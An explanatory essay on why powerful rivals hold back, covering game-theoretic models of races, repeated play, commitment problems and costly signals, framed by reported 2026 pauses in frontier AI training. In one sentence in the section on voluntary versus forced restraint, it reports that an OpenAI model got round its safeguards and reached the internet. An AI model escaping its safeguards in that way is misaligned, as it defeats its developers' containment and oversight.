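# Self-restraint by powerful rivals in theory and evidence

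## What counts as self-restraint between rivals

In late November 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it had delayed the next large training run for its Claude models from November until at least January to work on security and safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic's competitors remained free to continue training.

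An actor shows self-restraint when it does not take a dangerous step that it could take and expects to gain from, and nobody forces it to hold back. The actor may be a state with a weapons programme, a company, or a community of scientists. Self-restraint between rivals is puzzling because whoever stops seems to give the advantage to whoever carries on.

In the phrase "expects to gain", gain means the lead, the revenue or the military advantage that the step would bring if it went well. It does not mean the net benefit after the actor has weighed every fear and scruple. Under that definition no sensible actor would ever restrain itself, since anyone who holds back has presumably judged that to be the better course. An actor that sees what it could gain, is able to take the step and chooses not to has restrained itself, even if it did so out of fear for its own safety.

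Other writers use narrower definitions. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines technological restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, which excludes a six-week delay. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects only cases in which an actor passed up substantial value because of harms that would not directly affect it. This excludes a government that holds back because its own cities might be destroyed. Together, these exclusions would rule out much of the restraint between rivals, where pauses are often short and a disaster might affect everybody. The definition used here therefore sets no minimum duration and requires no particular motive.

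### What only looks like restraint

It is easy to confuse restraint with inability. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people tend to dismiss real cases of restraint by assuming that the technology would never have worked. Some of his own examples are hard to classify. The physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of their cost and worries about risk, and it is not obvious how much each mattered. Whether a case counts as restraint depends on what the actor believed at the time, because a state that wrongly thinks a weapon is impossible gives up nothing by not building it.

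From the outside, lack of interest looks the same as self-restraint. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s and then declined. Maas attributes the decline to buyers' taste for touring and for engines they thought more masculine, but the weak batteries of the day would explain it just as well. On either explanation, carmakers did not forgo something they wanted. To deal with this problem, AI Impacts keeps a broad list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and a separate list of resisted temptations. The separate list includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, with an estimated value of one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. The temptation is enormous for the world as a whole but smaller for any single country, because a cooler planet would benefit its rivals too, and a country that held back would lose little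 ground to them.

Coercion includes laws, embargoes and threats from a stronger power. It can even be imaginary. According to Maas, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a widespread and mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. Treaties are harder to classify. A state restrains itself if it signs freely and could later withdraw, but not if it signs under threat of invasion. It also matters whose restraint is in question, since Japan's Tokugawa shogunate chose to ban firearms but the gunsmiths had no choice.

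Companies face milder pressures from staff, customers and events, which make it even harder to distinguish voluntary restraint from forced restraint. Lotz reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, delayed training of its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI made that decision itself, but the incident had left it with fewer comfortable alternatives. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are not obvious.

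Some promises of restraint have not yet been tested. A promise to stop at some danger line requires no sacrifice until the actor reaches the line and has something to gain by crossing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He may well mean it, but the company does not have to give up anything to keep this promise as long as he believes AI can be built safely.

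### On what terms, and at what stage

Restraint is unilateral when an actor holds back regardless of what its rival does, and reciprocal when two actors each hold back in response to the other. A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back only while a stated condition is met, often that rivals hold back too. Unlike reciprocal restraint, which is already happening, a conditional commitment may never lead to any restraint.

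A company can take one step alone while making its general policy conditional on what its rivals do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan that Amodei published in September 2026. Each company that trains the most capable models would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this, and governments would seek a wider agreement. Anthropic committed itself to admitting evaluators whether or not others did. This is oversight rather than restraint, but it could make restraint visible. On the other steps, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October share prospectus as saying that it would pace itself only if the whole industry did. Yet the same prospectus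 disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed a training run by more than a month, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

Conditions on a pledge of restraint protect an actor from being the only one to stop, but they also make it easy never to stop at all. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, arguing that at least one rival never would. The objection is stronger the more parties must agree, and weaker when there are only two rivals and each can see what the other is doing.

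An actor may also make its restraint conditional on its own readiness. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. This condition does not depend on rivals' conduct, and the company itself judges whether it has made enough progress.

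An actor can also hold back at different stages, by declining to develop a technology, test it, deploy it or use it. A state can build a bomb and never test it, or station missiles for decades without firing one. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on the case of hesitation over human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Anthropic's delay concerns development, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that it does not affect products already on sale. The company also announced a trial rule about use, under which it waits 14 days before applying a newly trained frontier model to research on making later models more capable.

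Restraint is more reassuring to a rival when it begins at an earlier stage. An actor that has built and tested something but not deployed it can reverse its decision quickly, while one that never built it would need time to catch up. However, outsiders may find it harder to observe that no development is happening in a laboratory than that nothing has gone on sale.

### Three games

Game theorists model a rivalry by specifying each side's choices and the value it puts on each outcome. Suppose that A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain (hold back) or to race (press ahead). Racing risks a disaster that would hit both sides, whichever caused it, and that each side counts as a loss of 20. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if one side races and 20 per cent if both do, so each racer adds an expected loss of 2 for each side.

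The payoffs also depend on what a side gains by getting ahead and what it loses by falling behind. If both race, neither gets ahead and only the risk remains. In each cell of the tables, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Mutual restraint counts as 0.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Suppose getting ahead is worth 4, falling behind is worth −4, and both sides lose 2 when one races alone. The side that races then gets 4 − 2 = 2, and the side left behind gets −4 − 2 = −6.

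| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. If B races, A gets −4 by racing and −6 by restraining. The only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone, is for both to race. Each then gets −4, although each would get 0 if both restrained. This result holds for a single meeting. If the two sides expect to meet again and their discount factor, the weight they put on later payoffs, is high enough, restraint can leave them better off.

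In the **assurance game**, each side prefers to restrain itself if it expects the other to do the same, and to race if it expects the other to race. Suppose a side gains only 1 by getting ahead but still loses 4 by falling behind. Each side now wants the technology mainly to avoid being the one without it.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −6 | −4, −4 |

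Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, A should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is greater than two in three. Two sides that both want restraint can still end up racing because they doubt each other's restraint.

**Chicken** takes its name from two drivers who steer at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Here a player gains 4 by getting ahead and loses only 1 by falling behind.

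| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −4, −4 |

Each side wants to race if the other restrains and to restrain if the other races. If each side settles on one choice, the outcome is stable only when exactly one of them races. Expectations work the opposite way from the assurance game. A should restrain only if it thinks B is less than one-third likely to restrain, so a side known for caution encourages its rival to race.

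The disaster is the same in all three tables. Here *v* is the value of getting ahead, *l* is the loss from falling behind, and *h* is how much a side's racing adds to its own expected harm (2 in the tables). A side races against a restrained rival if *v* is greater than *h*, and against a racing rival if *l* is greater than *h*. If both conditions hold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only *l* is greater than *h*, it is an assurance game, and if only *v* is, it is chicken. If neither is, each side restrains itself whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma.

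Fear of the disaster can therefore change the game even if the prize stays the same. With the assurance game's values of 1 for getting ahead and 4 for falling behind, the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma when the disaster's loss is below 10 and an assurance game when it is between 10 and 40. Above 40, each side holds back whatever the other does. With chicken's values, the thresholds are the same, but the middle range is a game of chicken. Changing the estimated probability of disaster has the same effect as changing its size, so two advisers who disagree about the odds may also disagree about which game their government is in.

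The tables assume that every racer is equally dangerous, but actors often believe otherwise. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley uses illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. He suggests perhaps an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic moves fast, against 60 per cent if somebody else does. On those figures, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid if the figures are right, but every competitor can reason the same way about itself. If all of them do, they all race, and at least some of them are wrong about being safer than the others.

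The two sides may also have different payoffs. If B has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, B will race, and A will race too once it knows this, even if A would gladly have held back had B done the same. Racing by itself is therefore little evidence of what an actor wanted. Public statements are not much better evidence, since a side that intends to race whatever happens has every reason to claim that it would stop if the others did.

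### Four questions for each case

The cases in later sections range from nerve gas to gene editing, and the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. **Could the actor have gone ahead?** It needed the means, and it needed to know that it had them. A "no" points to inability or coercion.
2. **Did holding back cost it something?** Lost revenue, a lost lead or a weaker military position all count. Anthropic's prospectus warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind competitors, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A warning of that sort describes a possible cost, and a later observer would still have to find out whether the company paid it.
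3. **Could outsiders check?** Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs and called it a pause. Without access to the original schedule, nobody outside the company can rule that out.
4. **What did the rival do?** It may have held back in turn, carried on as before, or used the opening to get ahead. The answer separates reciprocal from one-sided restraint, and it bears on whether the restraint made the world any safer.

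Few cases have clear answers to all four questions. In particular, how much an actor gives up often doesn't match how visible the decision is. An actor's largest sacrifice may be abandoning a secret project, which outsiders may hear about decades later or never. For this reason, Maas suspects in the Verfassungsblog essay that there are more real cases than documented ones. He may be right, but undocumented cases can't help explain why actors hold back.

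Researchers have studied self-restraint between rivals in four ways. Theorists can work out what rational players would do given certain payoffs, but not what payoffs a real government or company has. Experimenters can change one condition at a time, such as whether players see each other's moves, and so find out what caused a change in behaviour. However, the players usually risk little or no money, and no one's country is at stake. Statistical studies cover many real decisions at once, but they have a persistent problem with selection effects. Those who promise restraint may be those who would have shown it anyway, so a promise can appear to have worked when it changed nothing. Historians can follow a single decision through minutes and letters and sometimes recover the motive, but they have few cases, chosen partly because the records survived.

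## When expected future dealings make restraint pay

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each side races because its choice can't affect how the other treats it later. But neighbouring states, or companies in the same industry, usually deal with each other repeatedly. If they face the same choice every year, a side that races this year can expect its rival to race next year, and the expected harm from that may outweigh the immediate gain.

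Four letters stand for the payoffs. T is what a side gets by racing alone, R is what each gets if both restrain, P is what each gets if both race, and S is what a side gets if it restrains while the other races. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the game looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### How patient the rivals must be

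Suppose the two sides play this game every year indefinitely, and each restrains itself until either side races, then races every year after that. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. With a discount factor of δ, a payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes next year and δ² if it comes the year after.

A side that keeps to the rule gets R every year. The total, R + δR + δ²R and so on, comes to R/(1 − δ). A side that breaks the rule gets T once and P in every later year, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

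R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.8, permanent restraint is worth 15 and a breach is worth 9. At 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and a breach is worth about 5.7, so both sides race.

The threat of permanent retaliation is believable because, once each side expects the other to race, neither gains by restraining alone. The threat deters more when mutual racing is worse. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual racing carried a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the same formula gives a threshold of only one third. The retaliator would also run that risk, which is a difficulty for models in which a disaster would harm both sides.

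Suppose the prize is larger, with T rising to 20 and S falling to −20 so that the two rivals cannot do better by taking turns to race. The threshold becomes (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or about 0.89. S does not affect it, because only the victim of a breach receives S. At a discount factor of 0.8, restraint is still worth 15, but a breach is now worth 24.

A "year" in this calculation means the time a side can race before its rival notices and responds. The political scientist James Fearon makes this delay explicit in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He derives a version of the condition in which restraint becomes easier to enforce as the detection lag shortens, so better monitoring can make up for impatience. If both sides discount the future at 0.9 a year, they can sustain restraint with a lag of up to six and a half years when T is 5, but barely more than one year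 when T is 20.

### A prize that ends the rivalry

So far the rivalry has had no end. Suppose instead that each year one side wins for good with probability q, and that q is the same however the two sides behave. Next year's dealings then take place only with probability 1 − q, so the discount factor in the condition becomes δ(1 − q). The gains from winning don't affect the comparison, because a side's chance of receiving them is the same whether it restrains itself or races.

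With δ = 0.95, restraint can be sustained if the yearly chance that the rivalry ends is no more than 47 per cent when T = 5, or about 6 per cent when T = 20.

This is still too favourable to restraint, because a side usually races in the hope of raising its own chance of winning. Suppose nobody wins for good while both restrain, but a side that races alone has a chance w of doing so. The winner gets W every year from then on. If the attempt fails, the other side retaliates and both get P. For a very patient side, the gain in the year of the breach hardly counts, and restraint pays only if

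R ≥ wW + (1 − w)P.

With R = 3, P = 1 and W = 10, this holds only while w is below about 22 per cent. Above that level, no discount factor is high enough to sustain restraint. Patience normally favours restraint because retaliation is permanent, but here it also gives more weight to the permanent gains from victory.

Fearon notices the same problem in civil wars. A faction that breaks a power-sharing agreement and seizes the state may be able to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, leaving nobody to retaliate. Rivals can therefore deter each other if they expect a breach to bring a temporary lead, but may be unable to if they expect it to settle the contest, even when they are just as patient and just as able to watch each other.

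### What the folk theorem allows

Repeated play can sustain many outcomes besides restraint, and by strategies other than grim trigger. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved it for players who discount the future. In a two-player game repeated forever, a feasible outcome can arise in equilibrium if both players are patient enough and the outcome gives each player a higher average payoff than the lowest the other can force on that player.

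In the game above, each side can guarantee itself 1 a year by racing every year. Any arrangement that gives both sides more than 1 is therefore possible, including some very unequal ones. Suppose both restrain two years in three, and in the third year A races while B restrains. A averages about 3.7 and B averages 2. B may tolerate this indefinitely, because if it races in protest, it can expect 1 a year from then on.

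Permanent racing also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, the players race in every period if the discount factor is below one half, and at one half many other equilibria appear at once. Rasmusen (1992) describes the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. The theorem is therefore of limited use for prediction, because it shows that patient rivals could restrain themselves but is also consistent with two patient rivals racing for fifty years.

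Retaliation need not last for ever either. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof uses punishments of fixed length, after which the players return to the original arrangement. With a discount factor of 0.9 and T = 5, two years of mutual racing are enough to deter a breach. With T = 20, deterrence requires 28 years of racing. A government or company that threatened to race for 28 years over one violation would struggle to persuade anyone that its successors would carry out the threat.

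With more than two players, Fudenberg and Maskin also require that the players' interests differ enough for the group to reward those who punish a violator without rewarding the violator as well. Otherwise, because punishing hurts the punisher too, each player may leave it to the others. Restraint is also harder to sustain in a larger group because every player must meet the basic threshold, including the least patient and the one with the most to gain from a violation.

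### When everybody knows the last round

Suppose the two sides know they will play exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither has any later rounds to consider, so both race. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they know that nothing they do then will change the tenth, and they race in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every earlier one, so the only equilibrium is for both to race from the start.

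A race with a known finishing date has this structure. If two laboratories both knew that one of them would achieve a decisive breakthrough in December 2030, neither could threaten to punish a breach in November 2030, and restraint would unravel backwards from that month. If they thought the breakthrough might come in any year, with chance q, restraint could survive as long as q was small.

The result is fragile in other ways. Fearon gives it little practical weight because it need not hold if the players are unsure which round is the last. Fudenberg and Maskin mention that experiments and anecdotes suggest people often cooperate in long but finite games. They develop one explanation, in which each player suspects the other might always reciprocate, even against their own interests. A calculating player then has a reason to imitate that behavior until near the end. If the game is long, a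 very small suspicion is enough. But by varying the kind of irrationality that players suspect in each other, Fudenberg and Maskin can obtain essentially every outcome that the folk theorem allows, so this explanation predicts restraint no more firmly than the folk theorem does.

Whether restraint unravels also depends on the game. The last round of a prisoner's dilemma has only one possible ending, so it cannot be used to reward or punish earlier choices. The last round of chicken has more than one, so it can. In a two-round game of chicken with the previous section's payoffs, the two sides could follow a rule under which both restrain in the first round and a coin toss decides which of them may race in the second. If one side races in the first round, it forfeits the toss and the other races in the second. A side that breaks the rule gains 2 immediately but loses 2.5 on average in the second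 round, so both restrain in the first round if their discount factor is at least 0.8.

### False alarms and hidden breaches

All of this assumes that each side learns what the other did. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members cannot observe each other's output. Each firm has promised to limit its output but sees only the market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then go back to limiting output.

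In equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. Every firm knows that low demand was the cause, yet they must still fight the price war because forgiving low prices would make cheating safe. An outsider who sees restraint break down occasionally may therefore be watching a successful arrangement. Among states, a burst of racing after an ambiguous intelligence report would not prove that either side had acted in bad faith.

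False alarms make restraint less valuable and so harder to sustain. Under permanent retaliation, for example, a side's monitoring might catch a real breach half the time and give a false alarm in one year out of ten. With T = 5, the discount factor must then be at least 0.77 instead of 0.5. With T = 20, no discount factor is high enough. Even where restraint is possible, a false alarm ends it after only ten years on average.

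Shorter punishments would limit the damage, which is why the firms in Green and Porter's model use them. In a race for a decisive prize, though, a return to racing may not be temporary, because one side may win during it.

Restraint is easier to sustain when the players can tell who broke the rule. In Green and Porter's market, a low price does not identify any particular firm, so all of them suffer. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that the folk theorem holds under imperfect monitoring if the public evidence can distinguish one player's deviations from another's. The group can then penalize the suspect and compensate the others instead of punishing everyone. The evidence need not be conclusive in any one year, as long as over time it points more towards the guilty party than towards anyone else.

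Restraint is also harder to sustain with more participants, because false alarms become more likely. If each participant independently has a 2 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm each year, the annual chance of at least one is about 4 per cent with two participants and about 18 per cent with ten. An arrangement that would last for decades between two rivals may last only a few years among ten, unless they can trace each alarm to its source.

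### Tit for tat and forgiveness

The folk theorem leaves open which rule players should follow. To explore this question, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament around 1980, inviting experts to submit programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and pairing every program with every other. *The Evolution of Cooperation* reports that the simplest entry won. It was tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which shows restraint in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod then held a larger tournament with 62 entries, some from amateurs. Tit for tat won again, even though the entrants knew the results of the first tournament.

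Axelrod concluded from the results that a successful program avoided needless conflict, responded when the other player raced without cause, forgave after responding, and behaved clearly enough for others to adapt to it. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the Axelrod documentation for software that reruns such tournaments, calls a strategy "nice" if it never races first.

Tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in any match. It won the tournaments because it did fairly well against almost every opponent and the scores were added up across matches. It would have failed in a contest where a player had to beat its rival to survive. No program could eliminate another in a match, and one that showed restraint at the wrong moment lost a few points and kept playing. The tournaments are therefore a better guide to trade disputes or routine military rivalry than to a race for a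 decisive prize.

Mistakes are tit for tat's other weakness. If A races once by accident, B races in the next round while A goes back to restraint, then A retaliates for B's retaliation, and so on. The two take turns getting 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 each instead of 3, until another mistake changes the pattern. If mistakes in either direction are equally likely, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes in the long run and average 2.25, however rare the mistakes are. Grim trigger does worse still, since both sides race for ever after one accident.

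A more forgiving version of tit for tat ignores some breaches at random, which breaks the chain of retaliation. If it ignored every breach, a rival could exploit it. With T = 5 and very patient players, a side can ignore up to one breach in three without making it profitable for its rival to race. With T = 20 and S = −20, it can ignore only about one in ten. A larger prize thus makes mistakes more dangerous, because it requires longer punishments and leaves less room to ignore accidents.

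### Bargaining over the terms

In the standard model, both sides already know what restraint requires. Real rivals first have to decide who gives up what, and Fearon's main argument is that this is harder when they expect to deal with each other for a long time.

His model has two phases. The two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and suffers losses for as long as they have no agreement. When one gives way, they begin a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreed terms.

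A low discount rate, meaning that the states care a lot about the future, makes any agreement easier to enforce. It also raises the total value of getting the better terms, since those terms will apply for longer, and makes another year of waiting seem a small loss. In one of Fearon's examples, the states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average delay is one year. With a discount rate of 1 per cent and everything else the same, his formula gives an average delay of ten years.

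Patient states can end up in deadlock in Fearon's model, but the model also has equilibria in which they settle sooner. It allows only two possible agreements, and if states can propose compromises, it is theoretically unclear whether patience causes delay. In his model, an even agreement between equally powerful states is also easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to break a lopsided agreement.

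Fearon's main illustration is the early Cold War. In a 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected better terms if he waited. Matthew Evangelista, whose work Fearon discusses, concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestricted race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. The memo fits Fearon's reading well, but it records one man's view, and a government can include both officials who are waiting for better terms and officials who prefer the race.

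Some evidence also suggests that bargaining is not the main obstacle. Drezner (2000) examined why international cooperation on economic sanctions fails and concluded that the main problem was enforcement. Governments backslid after agreeing, and private traders broke the sanctions for profit. Fearon himself warns that studies of negotiations may understate enforcement problems. States seldom bargain seriously over an agreement they expect the other side to break, and may sign something vague instead, so these cases rarely appear in the record of negotiations.

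A decisive prize makes agreements harder both to negotiate and to enforce. An agreement to stop usually preserves somebody's lead, and if that lead could determine who wins, the sides have strong reason to bargain hard over the terms. Fearon finds that states settle faster when the benefits of cooperation will be available only for a short time. But a short future also makes an agreement hard to enforce, so rivals who expect the contest to end soon may agree easily and then have little reason to comply.

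### When restraint changes the balance of power

In Fearon's model, states can punish each other as effectively next year as this year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers what happens when one side is growing stronger. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

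In Powell's model, two sides share a stream of benefits, and either can fight to secure a share of it permanently, though fighting destroys some of the total. Agreement breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could expect to secure by fighting.

Suppose fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, and the rising state's chance of winning will increase by Δ. If both sides are very patient, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, the declining state fights when the increase is more than 25 percentage points. If fighting destroys half or more, no increase is large enough to make it fight.

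Powell's condition covers any costly use of power that secures a lasting advantage, including a race for a decisive prize. Imagine a leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning if the race starts now. A joint pause would let its rival catch up, leaving each with a 50 per cent chance. The leader prefers to race now unless racing would destroy more than about 29 per cent of the prize. Even if it believes the rival sincerely wants a pause, it may refuse because the rival cannot bind itself to stay behind.

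Here the pause itself causes the shift. Powell finds the same mechanism where striking first gives an advantage, because a state that decides to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) accept that the two cases are equivalent but argue that existing accounts of the commitment problem are incomplete theories of war.

Powell argues that rivals' inability to divide a decisive prize does not by itself prevent agreement. They could draw lots, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning the fight, and both would expect to do better because they would avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw would have to let the other side take everything, and it has no reason to do that if it can still fight.

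Deterrence also costs money every year. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. The repeated game has a similar cost, because a side that threatens to resume racing must stay able to race. If that readiness costs each side 1 a year, R falls from 3 to 2 in the original example, and the threshold for restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

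Under Powell's condition, rivals are more likely to reach agreement when power shifts gradually. A shift of 20 percentage points in a single year may exceed the surplus even if the same shift spread over ten years would not, so rivals may be able to agree on a series of small steps but not on one large one. This works only if small steps produce small changes in power. Powell's counterexample is a mountain pass or a river whose capture suddenly improves one side's military position. A technology that gives little advantage until it works, and an overwhelming one afterwards, would pose the same problem.

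## How an actor can show that it will hold back

Restraint need not unravel in a game of known length if one side suspects that the other might be a reciprocator, a player that always follows tit for tat. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how far such a suspicion can sustain restraint. In their model, B sees a slight chance that A is a reciprocator rather than a calculating player with ordinary payoffs and no attachment to restraint.

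### A reputation for returning restraint

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds with the previous section's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), and B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is a reciprocator. If B races throughout, it gets 14 against a reciprocator, which restrains once and then retaliates, and 10 against a calculating A that also races throughout, for an average of 10.4. If B instead restrains until A first races, it gets 30 against a reciprocator and at least 9 against a calculating A, for an average of at least 11.1. B should therefore restrain at first, even though it thinks A is probably not a reciprocator.

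If A is calculating, it can take advantage of this by imitating a reciprocator for entirely selfish reasons. If it races in the first round, it gets 5, then 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If it restrains for five rounds and races in the sixth, it gets 24, as long as B has not raced first.

The imitation stops near the end because few rounds remain in which A can benefit from a good reputation. With three rounds to go, if B thinks a calculating A would race at once, B can expect 2.7 from giving A another chance and 3.4 from racing, so it does better to race. Once B is about to stop restraining itself, A gains nothing from further good behaviour and tries to race first.

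Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either side races has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the chance that A is a reciprocator but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs above and a 10 per cent chance, their formula guarantees that a calculating A will return B's restraint as long as more than 62 rounds remain. With a 1 per cent chance, the figure is about 600. They point out that these limits are loose. For one set of payoffs, the formula allows racing in the last ten rounds even if A is certainly a reciprocator, though B would then race only in the last one.

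A calculating player and a reciprocator behave identically during the long peaceful stretch, so B's estimate of A stays at 10 per cent until the end is near. An unbroken record of restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a rival will do when a decisive prize comes within reach, because a rival waiting for that moment would have built the same record.

Restraint can survive even if B knows that A is calculating, provided A is not sure that B knows. A keeps up the pretence and B pretends to believe it, because both do better that way. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* similarly finds that restraint becomes possible if the number of rounds falls very slightly short of being common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation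 in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and it appeared to predict behaviour well.

The model's result depends on what kind of player B suspects A might be. In a second version, Kreps and colleagues drop the tit-for-tat player and suppose instead that each side sees a small chance that the other prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Restraint until the last few rounds is then one possible equilibrium, but so is racing from the start. Restraint also requires each side to be unsure of the other's preferences. If B knows that A prefers racing alone, B knows that A will race in the last round, and restraint unravels as before.

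### How much trust restraint requires

The political scientist Andrew Kydd starts from this second kind of doubt in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, each of two sides must decide whether the other is trustworthy. A trustworthy side has the payoffs of an assurance game and would rather return restraint than exploit it. An untrustworthy side has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are illustrative.

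| Outcome for a side | If it is trustworthy | If it is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being trustworthy, in which case B will restrain. If A is trustworthy, it gets 4*p* on average by restraining and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by racing. Restraint is at least as good if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. A trustworthy side that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy will still race.

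The threshold depends heavily on what a side loses by holding back alone. If that outcome is worth −2 instead of 0, A needs to be 80 per cent sure of B. A's trust is also not enough by itself. If A is 90 per cent sure of B but knows that B is only 50 per cent sure of A, A expects B to race out of fear, so A races too.

### Signals an untrustworthy rival would not send

A trustworthy side would like to prove itself to a rival that doubts it. Words alone will not do this, and a signal that lowers the sender's payoff may not either. With the payoffs above, winning the rival's trust raises either type's payoff from 2 to 4. The trustworthy type gains because both sides now restrain, and the untrustworthy type gains because it can now race alone. If sending a signal lowers either type's payoff by 1, both will send it and the rival will learn nothing.

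The result is worse if exploitation is more profitable. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 to the untrustworthy side, so that it gains 3 by winning trust. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 2.5 is then worthwhile for the untrustworthy side but not for the trustworthy one, so only the untrustworthy side would send it.

A costly signal works only if an untrustworthy actor would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted, while a trustworthy actor would not. For example, a state might scrap equipment that it would need for an invasion but not for defence. If a peaceful state loses 1 by doing this, a would-be invader loses 4, and the value of being trusted is somewhere in between, only the peaceful state will do it. *Signals of belonging* (Macanovic et al., 2024) describes a second possibility, in which both lose the same amount by sending the signal but cooperators gain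 more from the cooperation that follows. This could happen if the benefits of mutual restraint build up over decades while a betrayal brings only a single gain. If the betrayal settles the contest for good, the larger gain is more likely to go to the cheat.

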